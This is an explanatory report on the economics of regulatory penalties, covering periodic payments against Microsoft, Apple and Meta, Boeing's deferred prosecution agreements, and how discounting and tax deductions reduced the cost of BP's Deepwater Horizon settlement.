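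Aridor, Che and Salz studied online travel companies. After the law took effect in May 2018, the number of consumers that a data company could observe on European sites fell by about 12.5%, as people used the new option to refuse tracking. The company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, which made each of them more valuable to advertisers and offset part of the loss.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, by Nouwens and colleagues, found widespread non-compliance among 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common consent tools in early 2020. Only 11.8% met three basic requirements: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. The study covered a single point in time and had no comparison group, so it can't show what effect the law had.

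None of these studies isolates the effect of a fine. The first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google in France, came in January 2019, after the drop in suppliers had faded. The biggest fines came later and fell on a few companies that have no good comparison group.

There is some evidence that enforcement short of a large fine matters. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato compared the privacy policies of German companies, whose regulators differ by state. Companies throughout Germany disclosed more after the GDPR, but their policies did not become easier to read on average. Policies were more readable in states whose regulators had larger budgets. Regulators can easily check whether a policy contains the required information, but judging its clarity takes more work. A larger budget therefore probably raises the risk of a sanction more for unclear policies than for incomplete ones.

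In 2021 noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies whose cookie banners it considered unlawful, and threatened to file the complaints unless the companies fixed the problems within a month. Together, the companies fixed 42% of the violations, but 82% of companies left at least one in place. There was no control group, and noyb judged the results itself. Still, the companies made those changes within weeks, before any regulator had opened a case.

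## Microsoft and penalties that grow each day

Unlike a one-off fine, a periodic penalty payment grows each day or week until the firm complies. Like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, it makes continued refusal expensive. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, imposed such a penalty on Microsoft in July 2006. According to IP-Watch's *European Commission fines Microsoft €280.5 million in antitrust case* (2006), the Commission had never before penalised a company for failing to comply with an antitrust decision.

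### When refusal stops paying

Suppose that a company earns €1 million a day by ignoring an order, and that the regulator charges it €1.5 million a day. The regulator is already watching, so the company has little chance of escaping notice. It loses €500,000 on each day of refusal and should comply at once. If the law caps the total penalty at €50 million, the result depends on how long the company can hold out:

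| Days of refusal | Gain | Net result without a cap | Net result with a €50 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | €30 million | –€15 million | –€15 million |
| 50 | €50 million | –€25 million | zero |
| 365 | €365 million | –€182.5 million | +€315 million |

The penalty reaches the cap after 33 days and then stops growing. A company that expects the dispute to last more than 50 days is better off refusing.

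The hope that a court will annul the penalty has a similar effect. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance of annulment, it expects to pay only €900,000 for each day of refusal, which is less than it gains. At these rates, any chance of annulment above one in three makes refusal profitable, even without a cap.

A daily penalty also lets the company keep whatever it earned before the order, so regulators usually impose a fine as well. Daily penalties don't help with harm that nobody can undo, such as an oil spill or the publication of a dangerous AI model.

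### The Microsoft payments, 2004–2012

In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position. Microsoft had bundled its media player with Windows. It had also withheld interoperability information, the technical details that competitors' work group servers needed to work properly with Windows PCs. These servers handle printing and log-ins for small offices. The Commission gave Microsoft 90 days to offer Windows without the player and 120 days to supply the information, according to *Microsoft's European Union Court Battle* (2009), a university case study. Microsoft asked the EU's courts to suspend these orders, and lost in December 2004.

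For the next year, Microsoft paid nothing extra for withholding the information. In November 2005 the Commission threatened to fine Microsoft up to €2 million a day from mid-December, and in July 2006 it imposed a fine of €280.5 million, which according to Out-Law was €1.5 million a day for 187 days. The Commission also raised the maximum to €3 million a day from the end of that month.

The dispute then moved to the price of the information. Microsoft first asked competitors for 2.98% of their product revenue for the information alone, and more for a patent licence. The Commission thought this far too high. It found that 166 of the 173 unpatented technologies were not innovative, according to slides by Kramler (2012), a Commission official. Microsoft cut its European rate to 0.5% in May 2007, after the Commission formally objected, and switched to a flat fee of €10,000 on 22 October 2007.

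In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million for overcharging until that date. This came to about €1.8 million a day, less than the €3 million the Commission could have imposed, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *Record Fine (EUR 899 million) Imposed on Microsoft Today*. In June 2012 the EU's General Court reduced the sum to €860 million. According to SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2012), it did so because the Commission itself had, until September 2007, allowed Microsoft to restrict the distribution of open-source products that used the information.

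The table compares the three original amounts with Microsoft's profit, converted at the exchange rates of the time.

| | Amount | Days covered | Per day | Compared with profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, 2004 | €497 million | – | – | 7.5% of that financial year's profit |
| Periodic payment, 2006 | €280.5 million | 187 | €1.5 million | about 6% of profit over those days |
| Periodic payment, 2008 | €899 million | 488 | €1.8 million | about 7% of profit over those days |

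The daily rates were also well below the legal maximum of 5% of average daily turnover, or about €4.5 million a day for Microsoft in 2005.

Deterrence depends on how much Microsoft gained by refusing to comply, and nobody has published an estimate of that gain. Its server software division had sales of about $11 billion in the year to June 2007. The second payment cost roughly $900 million a year, so refusing was worthwhile if it protected profits equal to more than about 8% of those sales. That is possible, because the benefits could continue after Microsoft complied. Baseline reported that rival server makers' markets had shriveled because they lacked the information. Customers who had switched to Microsoft would not all return once it complied.

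### Why Microsoft complied in October 2007

Daily penalties had been accruing for 22 months when Microsoft offered terms that the Commission accepted. If the daily rate alone had been enough, Microsoft would probably have complied much sooner. The timing fits better with Microsoft losing its appeal. On 17 September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the 2004 decision, and Microsoft soon announced that it would not appeal further, according to CMS's *European Commission fines Microsoft €889million*. Microsoft offered the new terms five weeks after the judgment.

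The daily penalties still put pressure on Microsoft. After the judgment, it could no longer expect the courts to excuse it from the order, and each further day of non-compliance could cost it up to €3 million. Without the daily penalty, it could have kept arguing about the price at little cost. Microsoft had also made partial concessions earlier. The 2006 payment was for incomplete documentation, while the 2008 payment was only for the price, so it had apparently dealt with most of the first complaint by then.

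The payments did not prevent a later violation. In 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a promise to let Windows users choose their web browser. The Commission described this as a distinct case (European Commission, 2013), and Microsoft blamed a technical error. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to end a particular refusal, but it begins only after the regulator has found the violation and ordered the company to stop.

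### Apple in the Netherlands and Meta in Norway

In August 2021 the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems or pay €5 million for each week it refused, up to €50 million. The penalties began in January 2022 and reached the cap ten weeks later. PYMNTS reports that Apple submitted a new proposal on 27 March, too late to avoid the last payment. The ACM later accepted that Apple's revised terms met this part of the order.

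Apple made €50 million in about five hours at its 2021 rate of profit, but €5 million a week was probably more than it earned from Dutch dating apps. For Apple to collect that much at a 30% commission, the apps would have needed sales of about €870 million a year, or €50 for every resident of the Netherlands. Apple had more at stake than those commissions, because regulators in other countries were attacking the same rule and a concession to one would have encouraged the rest. Because the penalty was capped, Apple knew in advance the most it could have to pay for resisting this order. Once it had paid the €50 million, only the prospect of a second order gave it a financial reason to comply, and the ACM confirmed that it would have needed to impose one if Apple had not changed its terms.

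Norway's daily fine on Meta was much smaller. In July 2023 the country's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using people's online behaviour to target advertisements. From 14 August it charged the company 1 million kroner (about €87,000) a day. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the decision and lost, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Meta paying a daily penalty in Norway for unlawful behavioural advertising* (2023) reports. The fine could run only until 3 November, so Meta could owe at most about 81 million kroner, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta faces €89,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads* (2023).

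One day's fine equaled little more than a minute of Meta's profit. Meta's revenue per European Facebook user was about $19 in the third quarter of 2023. If three million Norwegians used Facebook, Meta's revenue from them was about $620,000 a day, and the daily fine was about 15% of that. Meta therefore had a financial reason to continue the banned targeting if it accounted for more than 15% of the company's Norwegian revenue.

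Norway had more influence by taking the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which extended the ban across Europe in late October 2023. Within days Meta announced that users could either consent to behavioural advertising or pay for a subscription. In June 2024 a Norwegian appeals board ruled that the authority had no power to impose daily fines in cross-border cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Datatilsynet investigation into Meta Platforms Instagram and Facebook behavioural advertising practices*.

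### The Digital Markets Act

The EU now has a much stronger version of this power. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for the largest online platforms, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta May Face Daily Fines Over Pay-or-Consent Model* (2025). For Apple, the daily maximum is more than €50 million, according to The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026), while the Dutch cap for the whole dispute was €50 million.

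In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between consenting to the use of their data for personalized ads and paying for a subscription. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalty payments, according to JURIST's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta €700M for breaching Digital Markets Act* (2025).

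The maximum penalty, about $58 million a day, would almost certainly exceed what Apple gains in Europe. Apple told investors in 2024 that the EU accounted for about 7% of App Store revenue. Even if the store earned Apple $40 billion a year in commissions, the EU's share would be less than $8 million a day. Apple would expect to profit from refusing only if it put the chance of paying the maximum below about 13%, or if it was mainly protecting its fees in other countries.

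By August 2026 the Commission had threatened Meta and Apple with periodic payments but had not imposed any. In June 2025 it warned Meta that payments could start on the 27th. In December, Meta committed to offering a free version with less personalised advertising. The Financial Express' *Meta to offer choices on personal Facebook and Instagram ads* (2025) mentions this change alongside the warning. Apple negotiated for more than a year before announcing new terms, effective 1 October 2026. A spokesperson then told reporters that the Commission was not considering periodic payments "at this stage".

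These concessions may mean the threat worked without being carried out. But the Commission charged Apple no daily penalty while they negotiated. If it had charged €50 million a day from late June 2025 until the new terms took effect, Apple would have owed about €23 billion, or 46 times its fine. When a regulator doesn't carry out a threat, companies may also take the next one less seriously. Google will have seen how the Commission treated Apple and Meta. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 and gave it 60 days to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). That fine was only 0.76% of Google's annual profit (Trunzik, 2026, *EU-Rekordstrafen*).

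In its April 2026 resolution *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act*, the European Parliament called the first DMA fines relatively modest. It asked for a system in which the expected cost of non-compliance, including periodic payments, exceeds the cost of compliance "from the outset", to prevent strategic delay. The Commission already has the legal power to meet that standard in Apple's case, but it faces pressure not to use it. President Trump has attacked the EU's digital rules as trade barriers.

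### Disputes over what counts as compliance

A regulator can fine a company for each day of refusal only if it can tell whether the company is still refusing. Microsoft said in 2006 that the original decision was unclear and that it had spent two years trying in good faith to comply. It had also told the press that 300 engineers were working "day and night" on the documentation, according to a statement carried by LWN (2006). If a company really does not know what the regulator wants, a growing penalty may push it to give up more than the law requires.

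The Commission had ordered Microsoft to offer "reasonable" terms without naming a price, but in 2012 the General Court did not accept this vagueness as an excuse (Competition Bulletin, *"Imprecise legal concepts" are no excuse*, 2012). Judges sometimes take the objection seriously, though, as one did over Luxembourg's daily penalty on Amazon. Under the DMA, the Commission can reduce the problem by first issuing a decision that specifies what a company must do. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes two such decisions from March 2025, which set out how Apple must let other companies' devices and apps work with the iPhone. Apple has challenged both in court.

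Vague orders also make token compliance easier. Microsoft offered the information at a price that, in the Commission's view, made the offer pointless. Apple first told Dutch dating-app providers they could express an "interest" in using another payment system, and then made them choose between two options even though the ACM required it to allow both.

Critics see the same pattern in Apple's 2026 App Store terms for Europe. Apple cut its standard commission from 30% to 26%, but it charges 15% when an app sends a customer to the web to buy something, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* argues that this charge is largely the same fees that broke the law, under a new name. It also criticizes the Commission for negotiating in private and issuing no decision on the new terms, which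 leaves competitors nothing to challenge in court.

Court delays weaken a periodic penalty less than a fine, provided the penalty keeps accruing. Microsoft ran up €1.14 billion in periodic payments while it waited for its judgment and then changed its prices, even after the later reduction. In the Netherlands, by contrast, no penalty is accruing on part of the dispute with Apple. A judge suspended that part in 2021, and a Rotterdam court did not uphold the ACM's decision until June 2025. Apple appealed, and the ACM then postponed enforcement on Apple's commission until six weeks after the final ruling, so Apple can keep charging the disputed commission in the meantime.

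## Boeing's 2021 deferred prosecution agreement

Microsoft's daily penalties added up for as long as it refused to comply. American prosecutors who settle with a company often rely instead on a criminal charge that they can take to trial if the company breaks its promises. Boeing accepted such a deal in January 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the deal, but the company still avoided a conviction.

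### How these agreements work

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge and then put the case on hold while the company pays, reforms and cooperates. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing set a three-year hold. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed that prosecutors could use its admission at a trial. If Boeing kept the terms, the department would ask the court to drop the charge six months after the three years ended. The department alone would decide whether Boeing had kept the terms.

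A non-prosecution agreement is similar but leaves no charge pending in court. A guilty plea is a conviction, and a judge passes sentence.

| | Non-prosecution agreement | Deferred prosecution agreement | Guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge in court | Usually none | Filed, then on hold | Filed |
| Conviction | No | No | Yes |
| Judge's role | Usually none | Approves the delay, but cannot review the terms | Accepts or rejects the plea, and passes sentence |
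| If the company breaks the terms | Prosecutors can file a charge | Prosecutors can go to trial | The judge can punish a breach of probation |

A conviction could matter more to Boeing than a fine. Experts told Fortune (2025) that one might have jeopardised the company's status as a federal contractor, and the US government provides more than a third of Boeing's revenue.

### What Boeing hid

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. It wanted pilots who already flew the previous 737 to need only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because sending them to a flight simulator would cost airlines far more. A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, decided how much training the pilots needed.

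The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in certain turns. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. In 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It later extended the software to nearly the whole speed range, including the speeds used around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who assessed airworthiness about the change, but not the training group.

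In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed the change to MCAS in a simulator. He wrote to a fellow pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two pilots then kept the change from the training group and got the group to delete MCAS from its report. The group approved the computer-based training, and pilots' manuals for American airlines left MCAS out. The group learned of the change only after the first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018. A second crash followed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

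### What the $2.5 billion paid for

The department announced that Boeing would pay a total of just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $243.6 million, about a tenth, was a criminal penalty. Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines whose aircraft were grounded, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families.

Boeing would have owed the airlines most or all of the $1.77 billion anyway. It had already set aside more than $8 billion to compensate customers for the grounding, and the agreement let it subtract what it had paid them. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* reported that Boeing took a charge of $743.6 million for the deal. That equals the penalty plus the families' fund, so the airlines' compensation added nothing to the loss Boeing recorded. The families' fund did add to what Boeing owed, because relatives who accepted money from it could still sue.

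The department based the fine on the $243.6 million that Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, a figure based on Boeing's own assessment. Federal sentencing guidelines multiply such a gain according to the company's culpability. Boeing's culpability score rose because someone with substantial authority had taken part in the offence or tolerated it. The score fell because the company had accepted responsibility and cooperated, although its response had frustrated the investigation for the first six months. The resulting range was one to two times the gain, and the department set the fine at the bottom of that range.

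A penalty equal to the gain deters only if detection is certain, but the FAA's training group discovered this deception because an aircraft crashed. The chance of detection may therefore have been little more than the chance of a crash. If Boeing had thought that chance was one in ten, the penalty would have had to exceed $2.4 billion to deter it, which is close to the headline penalty but ten times the part that was punishment.

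The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. That is a strong reason to avoid another crash but a weaker reason to be honest with a regulator, because a company that believes its aircraft is safe does not expect to bear those costs.

### An accident two days before the end

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, though nobody died. Investigators later found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel during production and put it back without four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. Shareholders accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety, but in July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

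The Justice Department still had six months to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises, and in May 2024 it declared a breach, for reasons given in an attachment to its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing had promised a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The breach the department found was Boeing's failure to extend this programme far enough into its factories, not the accident itself.

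Before delivering each aircraft to an American customer, Boeing certifies to the FAA that it is airworthy. The certificate's reliability depends on the factory's records. Senior executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work, which makes defects more likely. Boeing received numerous reports that staff had broken its rules on recording removed parts, and hundreds of reports about the stamps workers use to confirm a completed step. In April 2024 it told the department that workers at its South Carolina plant had stamped steps as complete when they were not.

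Boeing had reported to the department on its compliance at least every three months. The department had chosen not to appoint a monitor, an outsider who checks a company's reforms. It reasoned in 2021 that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. That may have been true of two pilots deceiving the FAA, but without a monitor, nobody independent was there to look for similar risks elsewhere in the company.

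### From a guilty plea to a non-prosecution agreement

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the FAA (Shepardson, Lampert and Prentice, 2024, *Boeing finalizes 737 MAX guilty plea deal, US outlines reasons*). The fine would have been $487.2 million, twice the gain from the fraud, with credit for the $243.6 million Boeing had already paid. The deal would also have placed Boeing under an independent monitor.

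Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected that the deal sidelined the court in choosing and supervising the monitor, that Boeing could veto a candidate, and that the department would consider diversity in choosing one. He wanted stronger supervision, but in May 2025 the department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement with no monitor. Boeing hires a compliance consultant, whom the department must approve. The agreement lasts two years from the consultant's appointment.

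| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770 million | – |
| Spending on Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety | – | $455 million |
| **Headline penalty** | **$2,513.6 million** | **$1,143.1 million** |
| Criminal penalty as share of headline | 10% | 21% |

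Boeing spends the $455 million on itself, counting from July 2024, and would have spent some of it anyway to repair its factories. The families complained that neither side had disclosed Boeing's earlier spending on safety and quality, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the $455 million was new.

Boeing also paid nothing extra for the breach, because the second $243.6 million only brought the total to the top of the range that had applied to the original offence in 2021.

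### The families' case against the deal

The families disagreed about the dismissal. Fortune (2025) reported that relatives of 29 victims formally opposed it, while the department told the court that the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the agreement. One parent of two young children wrote that a longer case would only prolong the family's suffering.

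The opponents' main objection to the fine was that it ignored the deaths. American law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence or twice the loss it caused. The families put Boeing's gain at $2.6 billion and the total loss at $11.2 billion, which would have allowed a fine of up to $22.3 billion. In *Government's Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the department answered that $243.6 million was the largest gain or loss it could prove beyond reasonable doubt. It also lacked the evidence to charge Boeing with a crime that included causing the deaths.

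O'Connor had already ruled that the passengers were victims of Boeing's crime, but victims' rights do not depend on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The law permits a fine based on harm, but in a case like this, prosecutors would have to prove a chain of events from a misleading report to a crash. The $243.6 million also covers only savings on training, not any orders Boeing might have lost to Airbus if the MAX had required simulator sessions.

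Second, the department argued that the families might receive less if the case went to trial. Experts had spent more than 3,000 hours estimating the families' losses, and even after a conviction, a judge could find the calculation too complicated and award nothing. The agreement guaranteed each victim's estate an equal share, about $1.3 million. The families had already received billions of dollars through lawsuits and the earlier fund. For comparison, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

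O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he agreed with many of the objections. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession. The department had cited a jury's 2022 acquittal of the former chief technical pilot. O'Connor replied that the pilot had claimed to be a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture, a defence that would hardly help Boeing. He also thought the agreement did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe. But a judge can refuse to drop a charge only if prosecutors act in bad faith, for example because of a bribe, and he found no sign of that.

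The judge might have achieved little by refusing to dismiss the charge, because the Justice Department had promised not to prosecute Boeing for this conduct even if he did.

The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in March 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the court held that victims have no right to challenge the merits of a dismissal. It also refused to review the 2021 agreement, which the department had negotiated without consulting the families, in violation of their rights. The court considered that dispute moot because Boeing's breach had released the department from the agreement. In 2023 the same court had told the families that their challenge came too early, and their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that it now came too late. In May the court declined to rehear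 the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

### Is Boeing typical?

Boeing's treatment after the breach was unusually mild. In 2015 the department found that the Swiss bank UBS had broken a non-prosecution agreement over interest-rate manipulation, and UBS pleaded guilty and paid $203 million. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, broke a 2019 deferred prosecution agreement over bribery, then pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid about $207 million more. Boeing had also agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected its plea.

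Repeat violations by companies that have already settled are common. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. In Lund and Sarin's data on listed companies, 22% of prosecutions were a company's second or later.

Neither figure separates companies that received agreements from those that were convicted. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had no measure of whether its agreements worked. Academics can compare how often the two groups reoffend, but these comparisons have a selection problem because prosecutors do not choose between an agreement and a conviction at random.

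Large listed companies often get agreements, while most convicted companies are small. Suppose that 30% of large companies and 5% of small ones face a second case within ten years, regardless of how the first was resolved. Agreements would then seem to cause six times as much reoffending as convictions, even if they had no effect. Selection by prosecutors can make agreements look better, because they favour companies that have cooperated and begun to reform, which may be less likely to reoffend anyway. Closures make convictions look better, since a convicted company that closes, as Arthur Andersen did, cannot reoffend.

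Deferred prosecution agreements also change what prosecutors find out. Boeing's agreement required it to report evidence of fraud against the FAA or its customers during the term. A company with this duty may look worse than a convicted competitor that doesn't report such evidence.

Boeing's record shows how much the definition of a repeat offender matters. The company was convicted in 1989 of obtaining secret military planning documents. In 2006 it signed a non-prosecution agreement over fraud in government contracting and paid $615 million, including a civil settlement. In 2015 it settled with the FAA over safety and quality. But the 2021 and 2025 agreements concern the same offence, and prosecutors never charged anyone over the false stamps. A study that merges cases about the same misconduct, as Lund and Sarin's does, would therefore count no new case after 2021, although the department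 found that Boeing had failed to do what it promised.

Researchers have avoided the selection problem when studying individuals. In Harris County, Texas, the share of defendants who could avoid a felony conviction by completing probation changed abruptly in 1994 and again in 2007. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel compared similar defendants on either side of these changes and found that avoiding a conviction roughly halved reoffending. One reason is that a criminal record makes it harder to find work, a problem that hardly applies to a company like Boeing. A similar study of companies would need a sudden change in prosecutors' policy and many more cases than the few dozen a year the Justice Department brings against large firms.

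### What the agreements achieved

Defenders of these agreements argue that they can change a company in ways that a fine cannot. Boeing did create a board committee on safety, have all its engineers report to the chief engineer, and introduce rules and training on how staff communicate with regulators. The department credited it with considerable improvements even when explaining the breach. But some of these changes came before the agreement, and Boeing had its own reasons to make them after two crashes. The reforms also dealt most directly with the kind of deception that prosecutors had already found.

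Boeing is a poor test of whether monitors work because it never had one. HSBC had a monitor for five years under its 2012 agreement, but an appeals court allowed the main report to stay secret, so outsiders could not judge how much the bank had improved. A monitor at Boeing might have noticed the missing removal records before a panel came off, or might have missed them by concentrating on communications with the FAA, which were the subject of the charge.

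The argument that agreements produce evidence is also only partly convincing here. Boeing identified witnesses and important documents and eventually told prosecutors everything relevant it knew about the individuals involved. They tried only the pilot, whom the jury acquitted, and said they lacked enough evidence to charge anyone above the two pilots. A trial of Boeing might have revealed more about its management, which is why some families wanted one, but it could have taken years.

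These benefits depend on the company believing that prosecutors will act if it breaks its promises. That was always doubtful with Boeing, because the government needs its aircraft. In March 2025, two months before the non-prosecution agreement, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter. The Fifth Circuit confirmed that the department can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. But Boeing has reason to doubt that the department would, since breaking the first agreement cost the company no more in fines than prosecutors could have sought in 2021.

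## Deepwater Horizon and what a penalty costs after deductions

Only a tenth of the $2.5 billion that Boeing agreed to pay in 2021 was a criminal penalty. The penalty made up about a quarter of BP's $20.8 billion civil settlement over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP could deduct most of the rest from its taxable income and spread the payments over more than fifteen years, so the settlement cost BP's shareholders much less than $20.8 billion.

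On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than three million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over nearly three months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. In 2015 BP settled with the federal government, five states and several hundred local governments, and the court approved the deal in April 2016. The amounts below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Consent Decree with BP for the Deepwater Horizon/Macondo Well Oil Spill*.

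| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
| Restoring natural resources, including $1 billion promised earlier | $8.1 billion |
| Environmental damage discovered later, and changes to restoration projects | up to $0.7 billion |
| Governments' costs, lost royalties and other federal claims | $0.6 billion |
| Economic losses of states and local governments | up to $5.9 billion |
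| **Headline penalty** | **$20.8 billion** |

Only the first row is a punishment. Because the judge found gross negligence, the law allowed a penalty of up to $4,300 for each of the 3.19 million barrels he counted, or $13.7 billion. Without that finding, which BP had appealed, the maximum would have been $1,100 a barrel, or $3.5 billion.

The *Consent Decree Among Defendant BP Exploration & Production Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2016) bars BP from deducting the penalty or the interest on it. The campaign group U.S. PIRG calculated in *Deepwater Horizon Settlement Comes with $5.35 Billion Tax Windfall* that BP could deduct the other $15.3 billion, or 74% of the settlement. David Uhlmann, a law professor and former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, thought the estimate sounded correct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP's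 $20.8-billion oil spill settlement may give it a huge tax deduction* (2015).

### From headline penalty to effective cost

The effective cost of a penalty is what the company's owners lose in the end. One way to write it is

C = s × (PV – T – I – K)

PV is the present value of the payments, the sum the company would have to invest today to cover them all. At 5% a year, $100 million due in ten years has a present value of $61 million. T is the present value of the tax relief, I is what insurers pay, and K is the value of any credits the company receives for things that cost it little or nothing. The last term, s, is the chance that the courts uphold the penalty on appeal. If a court might reduce the penalty without cancelling it, s is the share that the company expects to remain.

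C replaces F in the deterrence condition. The probability p then covers only the steps up to the authority's decision, because s already accounts for the appeal. The formula starts from the announced sum, so it leaves out any earlier discount from prosecutors, such as the one they gave Hynix.

BP's *Gulf of Mexico oil spill Government settlements* gives a year-by-year schedule of the company's remaining payments. BP pays the Clean Water Act penalty in fifteen annual instalments from 2017 to 2031, most of them $379 million, and the interest in 2032. The last payment to the states is due in 2033. The interest rate on the penalty is based on short-term government bond yields in 2014 and 2015. BP expected to owe $363 million in interest, which implies a rate of about 0.8% a year.

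The calculation below discounts each payment at 5% to the spring of 2016. It treats the $3 billion of the settlement missing from the schedule as paid at that time, and uses the 35% federal tax rate that applied when BP settled. Because BP had settled and had little outside insurance, s is 1 and I is zero. The calculation also sets K to zero.

| | Clean Water Act penalty | Everything else | Total |
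|---|---|---|---|
| Headline penalty | $5.50 billion | $15.30 billion | $20.80 billion |
| Present value at 5% | $3.93 billion | $11.14 billion | $15.07 billion |
| Tax relief at 35% | – | –$3.90 billion | –$3.90 billion |
| **Effective cost** | **$3.93 billion** | **$7.24 billion** | **$11.17 billion** |
| Effective cost as share of headline | 71% | 47% | 54% |

Delay saved BP more than tax relief did. The effective cost is $12.7 billion at a 3% discount rate and $9.4 billion at 8%. Inflation and growth also make the later instalments easier to pay. In its *2025* results (2026), BP expected to pay $1.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as scheduled. That was about twelve days' profit at the rate of the third quarter, when BP made $8.46 billion, according to Morningstar's *BP Slashes Net Debt as Earnings Soar* (2026).

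Besides the settlement, BP paid for the clean-up, private claims and a $4 billion criminal sentence. By July 2016 BP (2016) put the total at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax. If a spill costs $44 billion, skipping a safety test to save $10 million after tax is unprofitable when it raises the chance of a spill by more than about 1 in 4,400. Even after the deductions, BP therefore had a very strong reason to avoid a spill, provided that its managers estimated the risk correctly.

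### Tax relief and the 2017 change

Before December 2017, American companies could not deduct fines or similar penalties paid to a government, but they could usually deduct everything else. According to the tax law firm Wood LLP, this included restitution and punitive damages, and companies routinely deducted a payment unless it was completely clear that they could not.

This gave both sides in a negotiation a reason to call less of the money a penalty. Moving $1 billion from BP's penalty to restoration would have saved BP up to $350 million in tax without changing the announced total. How the government spends the money doesn't affect whether BP can deduct it. Under a law passed after the spill, 80% of BP's penalty also goes to restoration and economic recovery around the Gulf, but BP cannot deduct any of it.

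Congress tightened the rule in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. A company can no longer deduct what it pays to a government, or at a government's direction, over a violation or an investigation into one. The main exception is money for restitution, for repairing damage or for coming into compliance, and the court order or agreement must identify it as such. This is why Meta's multistate settlement specifies how much the states will report as restitution. The new rule doesn't apply to binding agreements made before the change, so BP kept its deductions, though most would probably have qualified under it anyway.

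The same law cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% starting in 2018. Companies can generally deduct payments of this kind only when they make them, so the cut made most of BP's deductions less valuable. This raises the settlement's effective cost from $11.2 billion to $12.2 billion.

Deductions let companies pass part of a penalty on to taxpayers, as critics say, but they weaken deterrence less than the figures suggest because the gain from a violation is usually taxable too. A company that earns $100 million from a violation and pays tax at 21% keeps $79 million. A deductible penalty of $100 million then costs it $79 million after tax, which cancels the gain, just as a $100 million penalty would if there were no tax. If the company cannot deduct the penalty, it ends up $21 million worse off. The comparison with C should therefore use the gain after tax.

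### Insurance and credits

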